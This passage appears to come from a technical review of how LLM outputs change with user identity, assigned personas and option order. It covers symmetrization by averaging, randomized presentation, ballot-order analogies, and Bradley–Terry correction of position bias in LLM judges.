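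The largest difference in hedging was between older US-born women and younger men. GPT-4's average hedging score was 0.40 for the women, 0.73 for younger US-born men and 0.77 for younger immigrant men. Llama's responses sounded less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men.

This is weak evidence of unequal treatment. The hedging gap is at most about half a word per reply. The researchers made 224 comparisons, covering all 28 pairs of identities on four measures in two models, and about 11 of those would fall below p = 0.05 if identity had no effect. The smallest p-value they report for hedging or positive tone is 0.012. They present the results as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. They also collected only one reply per prompt and identity, so they couldn't measure how much replies to the same prompt vary when the identity stays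 the same.

Demir and colleagues got a clearer result by keeping the reply fixed. They gave a reward model, which scores replies during training, the same reply under two prompts that differed only in a person's race or sex. The reply scored higher under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%. A constant bonus for one group wouldn't affect the training method they studied, because that method compares replies only with others to the same prompt. But replies also got extra points under the prompt that had produced them, which rewards the model being trained for tailoring its replies to each group. Ordinary training on these scores widened the differences between groups, so they tried training the model to earn equal rewards for both identities.

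### Identities that should change the answer

In a fairness audit, answers that barely change with identity are a good result, but they can be a failure when the task is to predict what different groups think. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) used the small model Mistral-7B to predict how groups of Americans answer survey questions. The identity in the prompt was a simulated respondent's, not the user's. Real surveys show that these groups differ.

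Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, for example changing both age and political party, and measured how much closer the prediction came to the new group's real answers. The average error was about 0.37, and the right identity reduced it by about 0.004, which is less than 2%. For an instruction-tuned version, the reduction was 3.9%. In one example, the real gap between people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 was 11 points, but the model's answers moved by only 1.7. The aggregate measure counts only movement towards the real answers, so it would miss a large change in the wrong direction.

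The model did contain information about how the groups differed. In one part of its network, differences between the groups' activations correlated with differences in their survey answers, at up to about 0.6, but the model made little use of this information when it answered. Constant answers therefore don't show that a model lacks information about a group or that it treats the group correctly.

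Other models overreact to an identity. Bui and colleagues gave their survey to 11 open models and told each one to answer as a professional from one of the three fields and countries. When playing medical professionals, the models chose the option of giving the same answer in every language 84% of the time, while 54% of real medical professionals chose it. When playing anthropologists, the models chose it 16% of the time, close to the 19% of real anthropologists who did. The models exaggerated the disagreement between the professions and missed the real differences between countries.

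### What an assigned character changes

Developers often tell a model to act as an expert, hoping for better answers. A role can change which facts the model uses and how it presents them, but it can't add facts the model never learned. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested expert roles on six models. Every version of the role lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and the shortest lowered it least. On open-ended tasks, long descriptions of an expert helped in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information. A role can also change whether a model complies with a request, since models told to act as a "Safety Monitor" refused more jailbreaks.

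*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found little difference in overall quality but large changes in how the models wrote. The roles worked best for advice in areas such as medicine and psychology. Several other studies, including one by Basil and colleagues (2025), found small or unpredictable effects on accuracy.

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) separately measured the aspects of a reply that an assigned role should not affect and those it may change. They took real requests in which users had assigned a role, such as a cardiologist writing a guideline for an emergency department, and made a second version of each without the role. Both versions included the same extra instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences. A program checked whether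 the replies followed these instructions, and language models scored the rest.

Adding the role reduced the share of replies that followed the extra instructions in all eight models, by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. Scores for expert depth rose by 8 to 20 points in six models and hardly changed in Claude and Llama. In one case, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about predicting sepsis turned a generic plan into one that warned about giving too much fluid to patients with brain injuries. The gain in depth remained after Ji and colleagues corrected for length. Replies with a role also contained slightly more unsupported details in most models, but they found that this was largely because the replies were longer.

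A single score would hide this trade-off between depth and following the user's instructions. A guideline written in the role of a cardiologist can reasonably go deeper than a general one, but the role is no reason to break the user's rule about commas. If a developer required identical replies with and without the role, this would remove the added depth as well as the errors.

### Naming the part that must stay fixed

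The requirement therefore has to specify which part of the answer it covers, through the choice of H in the formula. If H includes every word, the model can't use a user's name or explain a vaccine more simply to a child. But if H includes only the final verdict, the model can give one group confident advice and another group the same advice hesitantly. The table gives a reasonable choice of H for each of four requests.

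| Request | Feature that changes | Should stay fixed | May adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does this drug work? | Language | The mechanism | Vocabulary and examples |
| Which screening do I need? | User's country and sex | Accuracy and completeness | The tests and ages recommended |
| Should I negotiate my salary? | User's sex | The advice and how firmly the model gives it | Names and pronouns |
| Review this code as a security engineer | Assigned character | Facts and the user's format | Depth and choice of topics |

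For the screening question, the model should give different facts to different users but answer all of them equally well. To test this, a tester has to check each reply against the guideline that applies to that user and then compare the scores, because comparing the text of two replies can't show whether they are equally good.

People can disagree even about the salary question. If employers react worse to women who negotiate, a good adviser might recommend that everyone negotiate but also warn women about the reaction. A model that did the same would pass if H covered only the recommendation, but it would fail under Demir and colleagues' version, which also covers supporting information. They acknowledge that people can dispute their labels for when identity should matter, so a developer who trains on such labels is also taking a side in those disputes.

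## Averaging over all forms

When no single form can serve as the target, a developer can run the model on every form and average the outputs, which is called symmetrization. If the judge picks X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when X comes second, X scores 0.6 in either order. Symmetrization doesn't change the model's weights, so it also works with a model the developer can query but not train.

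### The averaging operator

The developer generates every form, runs the model on each, maps each output back to the underlying options and takes the mean:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g'^{-1}\big(f(g(x))\big)$$

Here G is the group of changes, |G| is the number of changes in it, and g′⁻¹ undoes the matching change to the output. If the output should stay the same under every change, g′⁻¹ does nothing and the formula is a plain average.

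The mapping matters for a judge that replies "first" or "second". This judge replies "first" with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.7 when Y does. Averaging these gives 0.8, which measures the judge's preference for the first position, not for X. To test the mapping, Tahmasebi and Weber gave 500 ARC-Challenge questions to Qwen2.5-7B with the options in 16 different orders. The model scored 91.8% in the original order and 94.6% when they translated each letter back to its option before taking a vote. Voting on the untranslated letters scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing.

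It takes only a few lines to prove that the average is invariant. Suppose the user supplies a different form, h(x), where h is some change in the group. With outputs already mapped back to the options, the average becomes

$$\bar f(h(x)) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(g(h(x))).$$

Doing h and then g is itself a change in the group. Because h can be undone, different choices of g give different combined changes. So as g runs through the group, the combined change also runs through every member exactly once. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so the average is the same. For the judge, the sum is 0.9 + 0.3 starting from X-then-Y and 0.3 + 0.9 starting from Y-then-X.

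Averaging a second time changes nothing, because every form already has the same output. Mathematicians call an operation with this property a projection. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) uses this property to split any function into a part that is the same for every form and a part that averages to zero over the orbit. The judge's scores of 0.9 and 0.3 split into 0.6 + 0.3 and 0.6 − 0.3. Averaging keeps the shared 0.6 and removes the +0.3 and −0.3, which sum to zero.

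Averaging over all forms requires outputs that have a mean, such as probabilities, scores or votes. Essays don't have a mean, so a developer who wants to symmetrize long replies must first extract a verdict or score from each.

### Three ways to combine two orders

The developer can combine the judge's two results by taking their arithmetic mean, averaging the log-odds, or declaring a winner only when both orders agree. All three rules are invariant because they treat the orders alike, but they give different results.

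| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | X 0.60 | Position adds a fixed amount to the probability |
| Average the log-odds | X 0.66 | Position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds |
| Require agreement | X 0.27, Y 0.07, tie 0.66 | Disagreement means the judge has no usable preference |

The mean of 0.60 is the chance that X wins if a coin toss decides the order, however position bias works. If the developer reads 0.60 as the preference the judge would have without position bias, they are assuming that coming first adds 0.3 to X's chance of winning and coming second subtracts 0.3. The same shifts can't apply to every pair, because an answer with a preference of 0.8 would win with probability 1.1 when it came first.

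*The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies the same additive split to judges that choose among five verdicts, from "A much better" (+2) to "B much better" (−2). Half the difference between the two orders gives the preference, and half the sum gives the position bias. The split is inaccurate near the ends of the scale. Suppose an answer deserves +2 and the judge adds half a point to whichever answer comes first. The judge gives +2, the maximum, when that answer comes first and −1.5 when it comes second, so the formula gives a preference of 1.75 instead of 2 and a bias of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

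Averaging log-odds avoids this problem, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. For X, it gives 0.66, the same as the model of Xu and colleagues with κ, the constant for position, set to zero. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fit a model of this kind to 21 judges and warn against averaging the probabilities first. Suppose five answers are ranked so that each is better than the next by 0.67 in log-odds, and the average probability is 0.60 for every neighbouring pair. A ranking fitted to those averages predicts that the top answer beats the bottom one 84% of the time, but the judge's own average for that pair is 87.5%. The averages therefore don't fit on any single scale of quality, even though the judge's underlying preferences do.

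The log-odds model can also reduce the number of runs needed. Cai and colleagues prove that a developer can sometimes separate quality from position without showing any pair in both orders. If the judge sees A before B, B before C and C before A, the differences in quality cancel out, so the three log-odds add up to three times the position bias. This only works if position adds the same constant every time.

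Averaging log-odds is sensitive to extreme probabilities. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.001 and 0.5, which average to about 0.03 in log-odds, compared with an arithmetic mean of about 0.25. If the judge gives a probability of exactly zero in one order, the log-odds average is zero whatever it gives in the other. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the rule as averaging the strength of several experts' evidence, and strong evidence ought to count for more. But the judge sees the same two answers in both orders, so an extreme probability in one order may come from position alone.

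With three or more options, both kinds of average can be inconsistent. Suppose one order gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The logarithmic rule gives A 0.63, but it gives 0.60 if the developer first merges B and C into "not A". The arithmetic mean gives 0.60 either way. If the developer instead discovers that C is invalid and drops it, the arithmetic mean gives A 0.75 when C is dropped after averaging and 0.76 when it is dropped before. The logarithmic rule gives 0.78 both times, a property that *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes. Dropping an option is a simple case of updating on new evidence, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no pooling formula is consistent under both merging and updating. These gaps are small compared with the effect of order itself.

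The agreement rule needs only verdicts, not probabilities. If the judge's two replies are independent random draws, X wins both with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and Y wins both with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The remaining 0.66 is the probability of a tie, which matches the log-odds average only by coincidence. At temperature 0 the judge always picks X in one order and Y in the other, so this pair always ties and the judge's overall lean towards X is lost.

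Ties under this rule depend on the judge as well as the answers. In a sample of 1,120 pairs from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the verdict failed to reverse for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B. With Llama as the judge, a developer who required agreement would get no winner for about three quarters of the pairs, but this would not show that the answers were equally good.

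### What averaging does to the variance

Part of the variation in a judge's scores comes from differences between questions and part from the order of the answers. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, separate the two:

$$\text{Var}_x\, f(x) = \text{Var}_x\, \bar f(x) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_g\, f(g(x))\big]$$

The left side is the variance of the model's output over random inputs. The first term on the right is the variance of the orbit averages, and the last term is the variance within an orbit, averaged over inputs.

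For example, suppose a judge sees two equally common questions. On the first, it picks the new chatbot's answer with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. On the second, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. If both orders are equally common, the four probabilities have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.10. The orbit averages are 0.6 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.01. The variance within each orbit is 0.09, so order causes 90% of the variation, and averaging removes that part without changing the mean.

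Since the mean doesn't change and the variance can't rise, the average has no more squared error than the original. Chen and colleagues prove the same for every convex loss. In one simulation, they estimated the means of a list of 100 random quantities whose distribution stayed the same when the list was reversed. Averaging each estimate with the one at the opposite position in the list halved the squared error.

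The result assumes that the data are symmetric, meaning that every form of an input is equally likely, but real data often aren't. Suppose the developer's script always puts the new chatbot's answer first. The judge's scores are then 0.9 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01. The orbit averages also have a variance of 0.01, so averaging moves the mean from 0.8 to 0.5 but doesn't reduce the variance.

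Chen and colleagues bound this shift by how far the distribution of outputs moves, on average, when the form changes. Here the swap lowers every score by 0.6 and leaving the form alone lowers it by zero, so the bound is their average, 0.3, which equals the shift. Chen and colleagues treat the shift as a bias that the developer has to weigh against any reduction in variance. In this example the developer should welcome the shift, because the script puts one answer first for reasons unrelated to quality.

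The shift can do harm when the order carries information, as with search results sorted by relevance. *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026) shows, for a statistical problem of this kind, that averaging lowers the expected squared error exactly when the error it removes is larger than the real difference between forms that it erases. Suppose the correct probability for X is 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, and the judge gives 0.9 and 0.3. The judge is off by 0.2 in each order, while the average of 0.6 is off by only 0.1, so averaging helps even though the correct answer depends on the order. If the correct probabilities were 0.85 and 0.35, the judge would be off by 0.05 in each order and the average by 0.25.

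### The cost of every order

*Janossy Pooling* (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2018) builds the average over orders into a neural network. The network runs one component on every ordering of its input list, averages the results and passes the average to a second component, which produces the answer. In principle, any function that ignores order can be written this way. But a list of n items requires n! runs, which is over three million for ten items.

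Letting the first component read only k of the n items at a time reduces the number of runs to n!/(n−k)!, or 90 for pairs from a list of ten. A judge that compares ten answers two at a time, in both orders, also needs 90 prompts.

Reading fewer items at a time limits what the average can capture. Murphy and colleagues trained networks to compute the variance of ten integers, which depends on the squared differences between pairs. With a simple second component, the typical error was 119 for a network that read one number at a time and 4.4 for one that read pairs. On the harder task of finding the range of five integers, accuracy was 4% with single numbers, 9% with pairs and 21% with triples. A more powerful second component raised accuracy to 97% even with single numbers, so this component can sometimes make up for what the average leaves out.

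Language models usually have to read the whole list, so developers cut the number of orders instead. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) uses cyclic shifts, the same rotations that Hanna and Feng used (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), which need only n runs for n options. It proves that the shifts exactly cancel position bias if each position adds a fixed offset to the probability of the option there. Across the shifts, every option gets every offset once, and the offsets sum to zero because the probabilities in each order must sum to 1.

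Cyclic shifts don't cancel effects that depend on an option's neighbours. In the four shifts of ABCD, A comes directly before B three times and never directly before C or D. If a strong answer makes the next one look weaker, a strong A hurts B in this way but not C or D. Over all 24 orders, A would come directly before each of the others equally often. The average over shifts isn't fully invariant either. The 24 orders fall into six sets of four shifts, so the result can take six different values, depending on which set the user's order belongs to.

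*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* adds the reversed shifts when judges choose a score from a five-point rubric, for ten orders in total. Each score then appears twice in every position, and 1 comes before 2 as often as after it. But 1 and 3 are still never neighbours. Ten random orders worked about as well as these balanced ones.

*Data Augmentation* (2026) explains that averaging over any subset of the forms preserves the part of the output that is the same for every form and only shrinks the rest. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that the number of random forms needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the size of the group. Their bound is loose for short lists. To guarantee with 95% confidence that at most half of the order-dependent part remains, it requires 222 random orders of five options, although only 120 exist. For the numberings of a 20-node network, it requires about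 1,300 out of 2 × 10¹⁸.

The measured results were better than the bound. On questions about networks, the part that depended on the form shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forms, so averaging over 16 random forms left about a quarter of it. Every network size tested, from 8 to 32 nodes, gave nearly the same result.

### Training on sampled orders

Running many orders takes even more compute during training, so developers often train on one random order at a time. Even in the long run, this minimizes the average of the losses on individual orders, which is a different objective from the loss of the averaged output.

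Suppose X is the correct answer and the loss is the negative logarithm of its probability. The averaged output is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.51. The separate outputs, 0.9 and 0.3, have losses of 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. Murphy and colleagues show that, for convex losses and a network whose output is the average itself, the sampled objective is never smaller than the loss of the averaged output.

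A judge that gives X 0.6 in both orders has a loss of 0.51 under either objective. This is the same loss as the judge with 0.9 and 0.3 when training the average, but a lower loss when training on sampled orders. Sampling therefore pushes the model itself towards invariance. Training the average only makes the combined output accurate, so the developer has to keep averaging whenever the model is in use, unless further training teaches the model to match the average in a single run.

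Training on transformed examples encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) point out that the resulting model may not be even approximately invariant, and they show that invariance learned in training can fail on data unlike the training data. For convex losses and symmetric data, they rank averaging the outputs above training on transformed examples, and both above doing neither. Murphy and colleagues likewise recommend averaging at test time after training on sampled orders. In their variance task, averaging over 20 random orders instead of using one cut the typical error from 1.43 to 1.20.

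Training on randomly sampled forms can make averaging unnecessary. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a very small language model to count the connections in a network, with the connections always listed in one standard form. The model was perfectly accurate on that form and 85% accurate on a random one. Averaging over 16 random forms raised the 85% to 99.5%. When they trained the same model on random forms instead, it became invariant, and averaging brought no improvement.

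### Choosing the weights

The average so far gives every order the same weight, and unequal weights can break invariance. If the developer gives a weight of 0.7 to the order the user supplied and 0.3 to the swapped order, X might score 0.72 when the user puts X first and 0.48 when the user puts Y first. If the developer instead gives 0.7 to the alphabetical order, X scores the same whichever order the user chose. Weights preserve invariance if they depend on the form the model reads and not on how the developer converted the user's form into it.

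Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance*, use this freedom to learn the weights. A small network that already respects the symmetry reads the input and assigns a probability to each change, and the researchers train it together with the main model. They require that the probabilities satisfy

$$p(g \mid x) = p(hg \mid h(x)),$$

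where hg means doing g and then h. In their formula, the model reads the input with g undone, so this condition gives each form the same weight wherever the input started. With equal weights, the main model has to cope with every form, and estimates from a few random forms vary a lot. Learned weights can concentrate on forms that the model handles well. On tasks with graphs and moving bodies, the results were competitive with those of networks designed for the particular symmetry.

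Equal weights are a possible default for orders, because each of the n! orders can have a weight of 1/n!, but not for units. A unit of length can have any positive size, and treating all sizes alike would mean giving units between 1 and 10 metres the same total probability as units between 10 and 100 metres, since multiplying by 10 turns one range into the other. There are infinitely many such ranges, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero or infinity, not 1, so no uniform distribution exists.

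Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the group is compact, which guarantees a uniform distribution. Kim and colleagues face the same problem with an object's location, which can shift by any distance. They subtract the object's centre from its coordinates before averaging over the other changes, then add it back. For lengths, the equivalent would be to convert everything to metres instead of averaging over units.

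A developer can still average over a short list of units, but the result then depends on which units are listed. Suppose a model approves a building plan with probability 0.8 when the lengths are in metric units and 0.2 when they are in feet. Averaging over metres and feet gives 0.5. Averaging over millimetres, centimetres, metres, kilometres and feet gives 0.68, although the developer has only added more ways to write the same metric lengths. Both procedures are invariant for the units on their lists.

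There is no complete list of wordings to average over, so if a program writes the paraphrases, the weights depend on how often it produces each kind. Suppose a model recommends an investment with probability 0.8 under gain wordings and 0.4 under loss wordings. Equal weights give an average of 0.6, but a paraphraser that writes nine gain wordings for every loss wording gives 0.76. Generating more paraphrases would make the estimate of 0.76 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.6. Averaging over languages also requires choosing weights, since a developer could count each language once or weight it by its number of speakers.

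Paraphrases can also change the question. Tahmasebi and Weber had a language model from a different family reword descriptions of networks. It preserved the network in 88% of rewordings for networks with 12 nodes and 67% for those with 24. Among the rewordings that preserved the network, averaging still improved the count of connections for 12 nodes. With 24 nodes, the average over rewordings was 87% accurate, compared with 100% for exact renumberings. When the model paraphrased its own prompts, the new versions were nearly identical to the old ones and averaging didn't help.

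### Stable wrong answers

Averaging helps most when a model makes different mistakes on different forms. When Qwen2.5-7B counted the connections in networks with 24 nodes, it was right on a random form 38% of the time, and it was right on all 16 forms that Tahmasebi and Weber tried for 6% of the networks. Voting over the 16 forms gave the right count for 92% of the networks. The wrong counts varied from form to form, so the right count usually got the most votes.

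Averaging preserves any mistake that the model makes in every form. Suppose Y is the better answer, and the judge's lead of 0.67 for X comes entirely from X being longer. Swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths, so the average is still 0.6 and X wins in both orders. The judge is now wrong every time, whereas before averaging it was right whenever Y came first.

Voting can make a shared error worse. Suppose each run independently gives the wrong answer 60% of the time. The mean error rate stays at 60% however many runs there are, but a majority of 15 runs is wrong 79% of the time. Tahmasebi and Weber saw this when they asked models whether small networks contained a loop. For networks without one, a single run wrongly answered "yes" 48% of the time, and the vote over all the forms did so 62% of the time.

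Removing position bias from a judge may not bring it closer to human opinion. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, averaging over rubric orders improved agreement with human raters mainly for judges with a strong position bias. After averaging, changing the order can't reveal the remaining errors, because every order gives the same result. Finding them requires outside information about the right answer. Cai and colleagues use a limited number of human comparisons for this, and give those comparisons more weight when the judges' preferences predict people's preferences poorly.

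## Presenting forms at random

Averaging over every order takes at least two calls to the model per question and works only for outputs that have a mean. A developer can avoid both requirements by drawing one order at random for each question and using the reply. The judge then picks X with probability 0.6, the same number averaging gives, but each verdict is still either X or Y.

Whether randomizing the order removes position bias depends on what the developer wants to guarantee. If the goal is for each answer to be the same in every form, averaging over both orders achieves it, but randomizing does not. Randomizing makes single verdicts less repeatable here. If the developer runs the same comparison twice and draws a new order each time, the verdicts disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, compared with 0.18 if X always comes first.

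A weaker guarantee is that, before the draw, the distribution of answers is the same whichever form the user typed. For example, X might have a 60% chance of winning whether the user typed it first or second, because the draw does not depend on the typed order. Random presentation provides this guarantee exactly, even for essays and other outputs that cannot be averaged.

A developer who compares two chatbots on a long test may care only that bias cancels across many questions. Random presentation also achieves this if each question gets its own draw. If the developer instead tosses one coin to set the order for a whole test of 1,000 questions like the judge's, both chatbots have the same chance of getting the favoured position, but X's share of wins will be near 90% or near 30%, never near the average of 60%.

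### Names on a ballot

Election officials face the same problem, because a ballot has to list the candidates in some order. Ohio State News' *Candidates Whose Names Are First On Ballot Receive Election Boost* describes how Ohio rotates the names so that each candidate comes first in about the same number of precincts. This cancels most of the advantage of coming first within a single race.

California instead draws a random alphabet before each election. *Results of Randomized Alphabet Drawing for the November 3, 2026, General Election* (California Secretary of State, 2026) lists an order that begins H, X, K, W, C and puts A tenth. In races that span the state's 80 Assembly districts, the top name moves to the bottom in the next district, according to the City of Agoura Hills, but candidates for the state legislature don't rotate. If Adams and Hall had run against each other for a legislative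 seat within one county, the drawing would have given them equal chances of being listed first, but its result would have put Hall first on every ballot.

Being listed first on a ballot can decide who wins. Kellogg Insight reports a study of California city council and school board elections in which about one in ten first-listed candidates won only because of their position. The gain also differs between candidates. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025), which covers more than 29,000 local elections in California, reports that being listed first raised the chance of winning by almost 9 percentage points for non-white women and by just under 2.5 for white men. So even when a fair draw gives every candidate the same chance of the top position, some candidates benefit more from it than others.

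Order can still affect the result of a close race when names are rotated. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* summarises a study of New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, where the order of names rotated by precinct. Candidates did better in first position in almost 90% of contests, and in almost 10% of those the gain was larger than the winner's margin. Rotation spread that gain across the candidates, while a single order would have given it all to one.

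### The same number of calls, spent three ways

Suppose a developer can afford K independent calls to the judge and wants to estimate the average of 0.60. Each reply counts as 1 if it names X and 0 if it names Y, and the estimate is the mean of the replies. The developer can use each order for half of the calls, draw an order at random for each call, or always put X first. The expected squared errors are

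$$\text{balanced: } \frac{0.15}{K}, \qquad \text{random: } \frac{0.24}{K}, \qquad \text{X always first: } 0.09 + \frac{0.09}{K}.$$

A reply that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 when X comes first and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 when it comes second. With balanced orders, X comes first in half of the replies, so the average variance is 0.15 and the mean of K replies has variance 0.15/K.

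With random orders, every reply names X with probability 0.6, so its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. By the variance decomposition from the previous section, 0.15 of this comes from the judge's sampling and 0.09 from the random choice of order. Balancing the orders removes the 0.09, so random orders need 1.6 times as many calls as balanced ones for the same accuracy.

When X always comes first, the estimate settles at 0.9 instead of 0.6. The squared difference is 0.3² = 0.09, and making more calls doesn't reduce it. The other 0.09 is the sampling variance of replies in that order, which shrinks as K grows. The two terms are equal only because of the numbers in this example.

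| Calls | Balanced | Random | X always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0024 | 0.0909 |

With a single call, the error is 0.18 if X comes first and 0.30 if Y comes first. A random order has an error of 0.24, the average of the two. So for one call on one question, a random order is no more accurate than picking a fixed order without knowing which is better. Its advantage is that the error doesn't repeat in the same direction on the next call or the next question.

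The calculation assumes that replies vary from call to call. At temperature 0, this judge would always pick whichever answer came first, so the average over the two orders would be 0.5. Two calls in opposite orders would give exactly 0.5. Random orders would have an error of 0.25/K, and a fixed order would have an error of 0.25 however many calls were made, because every reply would be the same.

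### Scoring rubrics in random order

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared the same three strategies on four datasets, using six real open-weight judges with 9 to 120 billion parameters. The judges read one text at a time and chose a score from a list of five descriptions, so the order of the descriptions could affect the score. Each strategy used ten calls per item. The balanced strategy used the five rotations of the list and their reversals, the random strategy drew ten orders at random, and the fixed strategy repeated the order from 1 to 5 ten times.

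Across the balanced orders, a judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On a dataset of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each of these positions close to 20% of the time. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options hardly changed the bias, but showing them two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, cut it by about a third.

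*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measured how well the average score from each strategy correlated with human ratings, which two of the datasets include. This gave 12 comparisons, one for each judge on each dataset. Random and balanced orders were statistically indistinguishable in 10 of them, and their correlations never differed by more than 0.015. Balanced orders gave higher correlations than the fixed order in 8 comparisons, by 0.018 to 0.083, and the other 4 were inconclusive. The chance variation that separates random from balanced orders in the calculation therefore made very little difference here after ten calls.

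For the judges that benefited, the first three orders provided about two thirds of the gain from using ten orders instead of one, and the first five provided about 85%. Repeating the fixed order ten times provided only 8% of the gain from ten balanced orders. The judges ran at temperature 0, so the repeated calls returned nearly identical scores.

This makes it harder to say how much of the improvement came from removing bias. Ten calls in different orders can average to 3.4, while ten identical replies can only average to a whole number such as 3. Finer scores may correlate better with human ratings even if position bias stays the same. The temperature tests suggest that this happens, since one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, agreed better with people at higher temperatures although its position bias didn't fall. A fixed order with sampling turned on would be a fairer comparison for all six judges.

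Order had a larger effect on rankings. In three of the datasets, each prompt has four candidate responses, which the study ranked once with balanced orders and once with the fixed order. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Its errors in different directions cancel in the average but can still change which response ranks first on a given prompt. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, since whole-number scores often leave several responses tied for first.

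Randomizing one list in a prompt leaves the order of other lists fixed. For example, a developer might shuffle the list of possible scores but always ask about coherence first. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria changed the scores in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift in a criterion's average was 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

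### Estimating the order effect and removing it

If the developer records the order used in each call, random presentation also lets them measure the judge's bias. Suppose X wins 90% of calls when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, and 57 of 100 random draws put it first. The expected share of wins for X is then 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.3 = 0.64, which is too high because X came first more than half the time. Calculating the share separately for each order and averaging the two brings the expected value back to 0.60. With a reasonable number of calls, this correction makes random orders almost as accurate as balanced ones. The correction fails only if every draw gives the same order, which happens about once in 500 times with ten calls.

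With many answers to compare, developers usually fit one model to all the verdicts. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a positive strength, and the chance that one answer beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. An answer of strength 3 beats an answer of strength 1 three times out of four. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) writes the same model with scores that are the logarithms of the strengths, so that the log-odds of a win equal the difference between two scores. Adding a term for order gives

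$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j + a\,b,$$

where s_i and s_j are the scores, a is 1 if answer i comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b is the judge's bias towards the first answer. For a single pair of answers, b is the constant κ of Xu and colleagues. Once the model has estimated b, the developer sets it to zero and ranks the answers by their scores.

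This works only if the order varies. If a new chatbot always came first against an old one, raising its lead by 1 and lowering b by 1 would leave every prediction unchanged.

The bias has to be estimated for each judge, and probably for each task. On answers to factual questions, Xu and colleagues' fitted values were +1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, +0.95 for GPT-5.1, +0.01 for DeepSeek-V4-pro and −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat. When two answers are equally good, these values mean that Claude Sonnet 4.6 favours the first by about 4 to 1 and DeepSeek-chat favours the second by about 11 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a value of only +0.05, although it strongly favoured the second summary in the *BayesJudge* test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 still found all the best answers in this test, so a large bias may do no harm when the answers differ greatly in quality.

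### Why balanced orders are not always enough

Balancing the orders keeps position from favouring either answer, but it also makes a biased judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *OSCAR*. Let D be the judge's probability of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its probability of picking the second. When the answers are close in quality, fitting the model without an order term gives an estimated sensitivity of roughly the judge's true sensitivity times 1 − D².

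The example judge has a b of 1.52, so it picks the first of two equal answers with probability 0.82, and D is 0.64. A small improvement in an answer changes the probability of picking it in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.147 for this judge and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for an unbiased one. The ratio is 0.59, which equals 1 − D². The judge therefore looks about 59% as sensitive as it is, even if every pair appears in both orders.

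Developers use estimated sensitivity to decide how much weight to give each judge, or which judges to drop. Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 judgments from four datasets. Adding the order term lowered the prediction error (log loss) on new comparisons by 14% to 23%. It also changed which three judges looked least sensitive on three of the datasets. On one of these, for example, Mixtral-8x7B moved from 19th of 20 judges to 15th. In a separate test of the formula on 15 judges, the measured loss of sensitivity closely matched 1 − D².

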